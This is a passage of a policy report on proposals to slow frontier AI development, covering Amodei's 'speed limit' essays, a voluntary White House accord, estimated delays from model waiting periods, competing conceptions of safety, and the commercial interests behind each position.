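Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing unsurprisingly disliked an essay that asked for its cooperation. But the foreign ministry complained about hostility, which does not amount to a refusal to negotiate. By the end of November, Amodei could cite a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it might help the two governments learn whether they can trust each other's reports.

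Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead, Chinese projects would overtake them, a limit that gives Trump's objection some force. His plan to slow down without China therefore depends on a lead that nobody can measure precisely and that the slowdown would use up.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

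1. Controls that monitor each model during training and use, including for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

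None of the layers limits how fast a company may make its AI more capable. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Each company also finds its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may hesitate to criticise it.

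Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both could agree to better checks because the accord's text left open whether companies should slow down, though it mentions that laws might follow. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a much stronger measure that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

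### What a two-week wait would achieve

On 30 November, Amodei's second essay set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to independent tests and allow evaluators to be embedded in the company. The law would also impose a speed limit on self-improvement and regulate the pace of AI development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models.

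Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. It had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

These measures would delay powerful AI by less time than they last, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that AI already makes their work 1.8 times as fast, and a new model would make it twice as fast. In 60 days with the old model, they do 108 days' worth of work instead of 120, and they can make up the difference in six days with the new one. The delay grows when the rule applies to one model after another, because each arrives later than it otherwise would.

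Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, have estimated the total effect.

| What would be delayed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | – | 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | – | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days | – |

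Both sets of estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses the large uncertainty. He estimates that the six-week training delay, which doesn't stop other research, would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, though he thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

In his first essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock's figures imply that gaining even one extra year would require a wait of almost six months after each new model, if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. The 14-day rule may still be useful practice, as Lifland says, because a company that has never held back a model can learn how before more depends on it.

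Lifland supports the assessments, tests and evaluators, but still wants many years of slowdown and an international agreement. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he claims only that an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. Cutting a 25 percent risk to 10 percent would fit that claim, but few people would call a 10 percent risk very small. Making the risks very small would therefore take either much faster progress in alignment than Lifland expects or a longer slowdown than Amodei has so far proposed.

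They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block a model that reached a dangerous level of capability until its safeguards had improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Counting chips is easier than judging whether safeguards are good enough, but a cap would also slow harmless research, and it would apply just as strictly to a company that had made its models safer. If talks with China failed, Lifland would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, so he too would be only as cautious as competition allowed.

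Others reject the whole approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver should stop the car. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can learn where the dangers lie while development continues. Amodei believes that today's models let researchers foresee some of those dangers. The success of their safety work would be better evidence on that point than either man's confidence.

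### What the proposals would protect

Each proposal assumes something about what "safe" means, though few state it. The table is an interpretation based on the five conceptions of safety from earlier in the report.

| Proposal | Main conception of safety | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Avoiding catastrophe, though they could check any standard | Outside specialists |
| White House accord | Avoiding catastrophe, with some attention to lesser harms | The company, its auditor and its board |
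| Waiting periods | Keeping humans in control | The company, or an agency that sets the length |
| Caps on hazard | Avoiding catastrophe, with an explicit limit on risk | Outside assessors |

Only a hazard cap comes with a number. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1 percent existential risk per month. A cap at that level would allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year, more than twice the median researcher's 2023 estimate of the total risk.

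Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested another standard to ABC News. He asked what would happen if people judged AI as they judge airlines, by whether flights arrive on time and without crashing. That is close to the engineers' idea of acceptable risk. But airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate an AI disaster that killed everyone.

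No proposal in the table directly protects human capability. Waiting periods come closest, because they are meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. They would give researchers time to study a new model before using it to build another. But they wouldn't ensure that researchers could study the model without AI, and a company could use the 14 days to have an older model write the safety report.

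Outside AI companies, the proposals would at most postpone the loss of skill. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed the automation of most office work by up to five months, workers would get up to that much more practice. Inside the companies, embedded evaluators could do more if the companies asked them to. Each year they could have engineers look for a planted fault with and without AI help, and report whether the unaided results were getting worse. The public's wish to protect workers gives governments a reason to try similar tests in hospitals and offices, although people may have been thinking of wages rather than skill.

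### Who gains from rules and who gains from speed

Companies that call for regulation may benefit from it. A large company can afford auditors, lawyers and offices for evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, and a limit on everyone's speed protects whoever is ahead. Amodei says one advantage of coordination is that leading developers could keep their commercial position. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules that it didn't choose.

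Some of what Amodei asks for would be inconvenient for his company, Anthropic. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and doesn't want compliance with those laws to protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted only to capture its regulator would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic says that it competes to lead on safety so that others will copy it, and being a leading company gives it more influence. But Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei on both legal points, worries that staying in the lead also encourages others to build superintelligence faster.

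Investors have an interest in speed. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Basu reports that its prospectus, leaked before the sale, laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning might be sincere, but companies also list risks in a prospectus so that investors can't later claim they weren't told. The Straits Times links this kind of pressure to the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days. On the day of the announcement, the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading. The rise suggests that a two-week wait didn't alarm investors, but it doesn't show how they would react to one that made the company lose its lead.

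OpenAI put off its own stock market listing. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay may be a sacrifice, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will want a return just as public shareholders would.

Opponents of a slowdown also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to build AI faster, and a president who promises American dominance has a political reason to dismiss anything that might delay it. These interests don't make either side wrong about the danger, but they do make a public commitment more informative when it requires a sacrifice and outsiders can check whether it is kept. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small sacrifice, but its embedded evaluators could at least report whether the company observes it.
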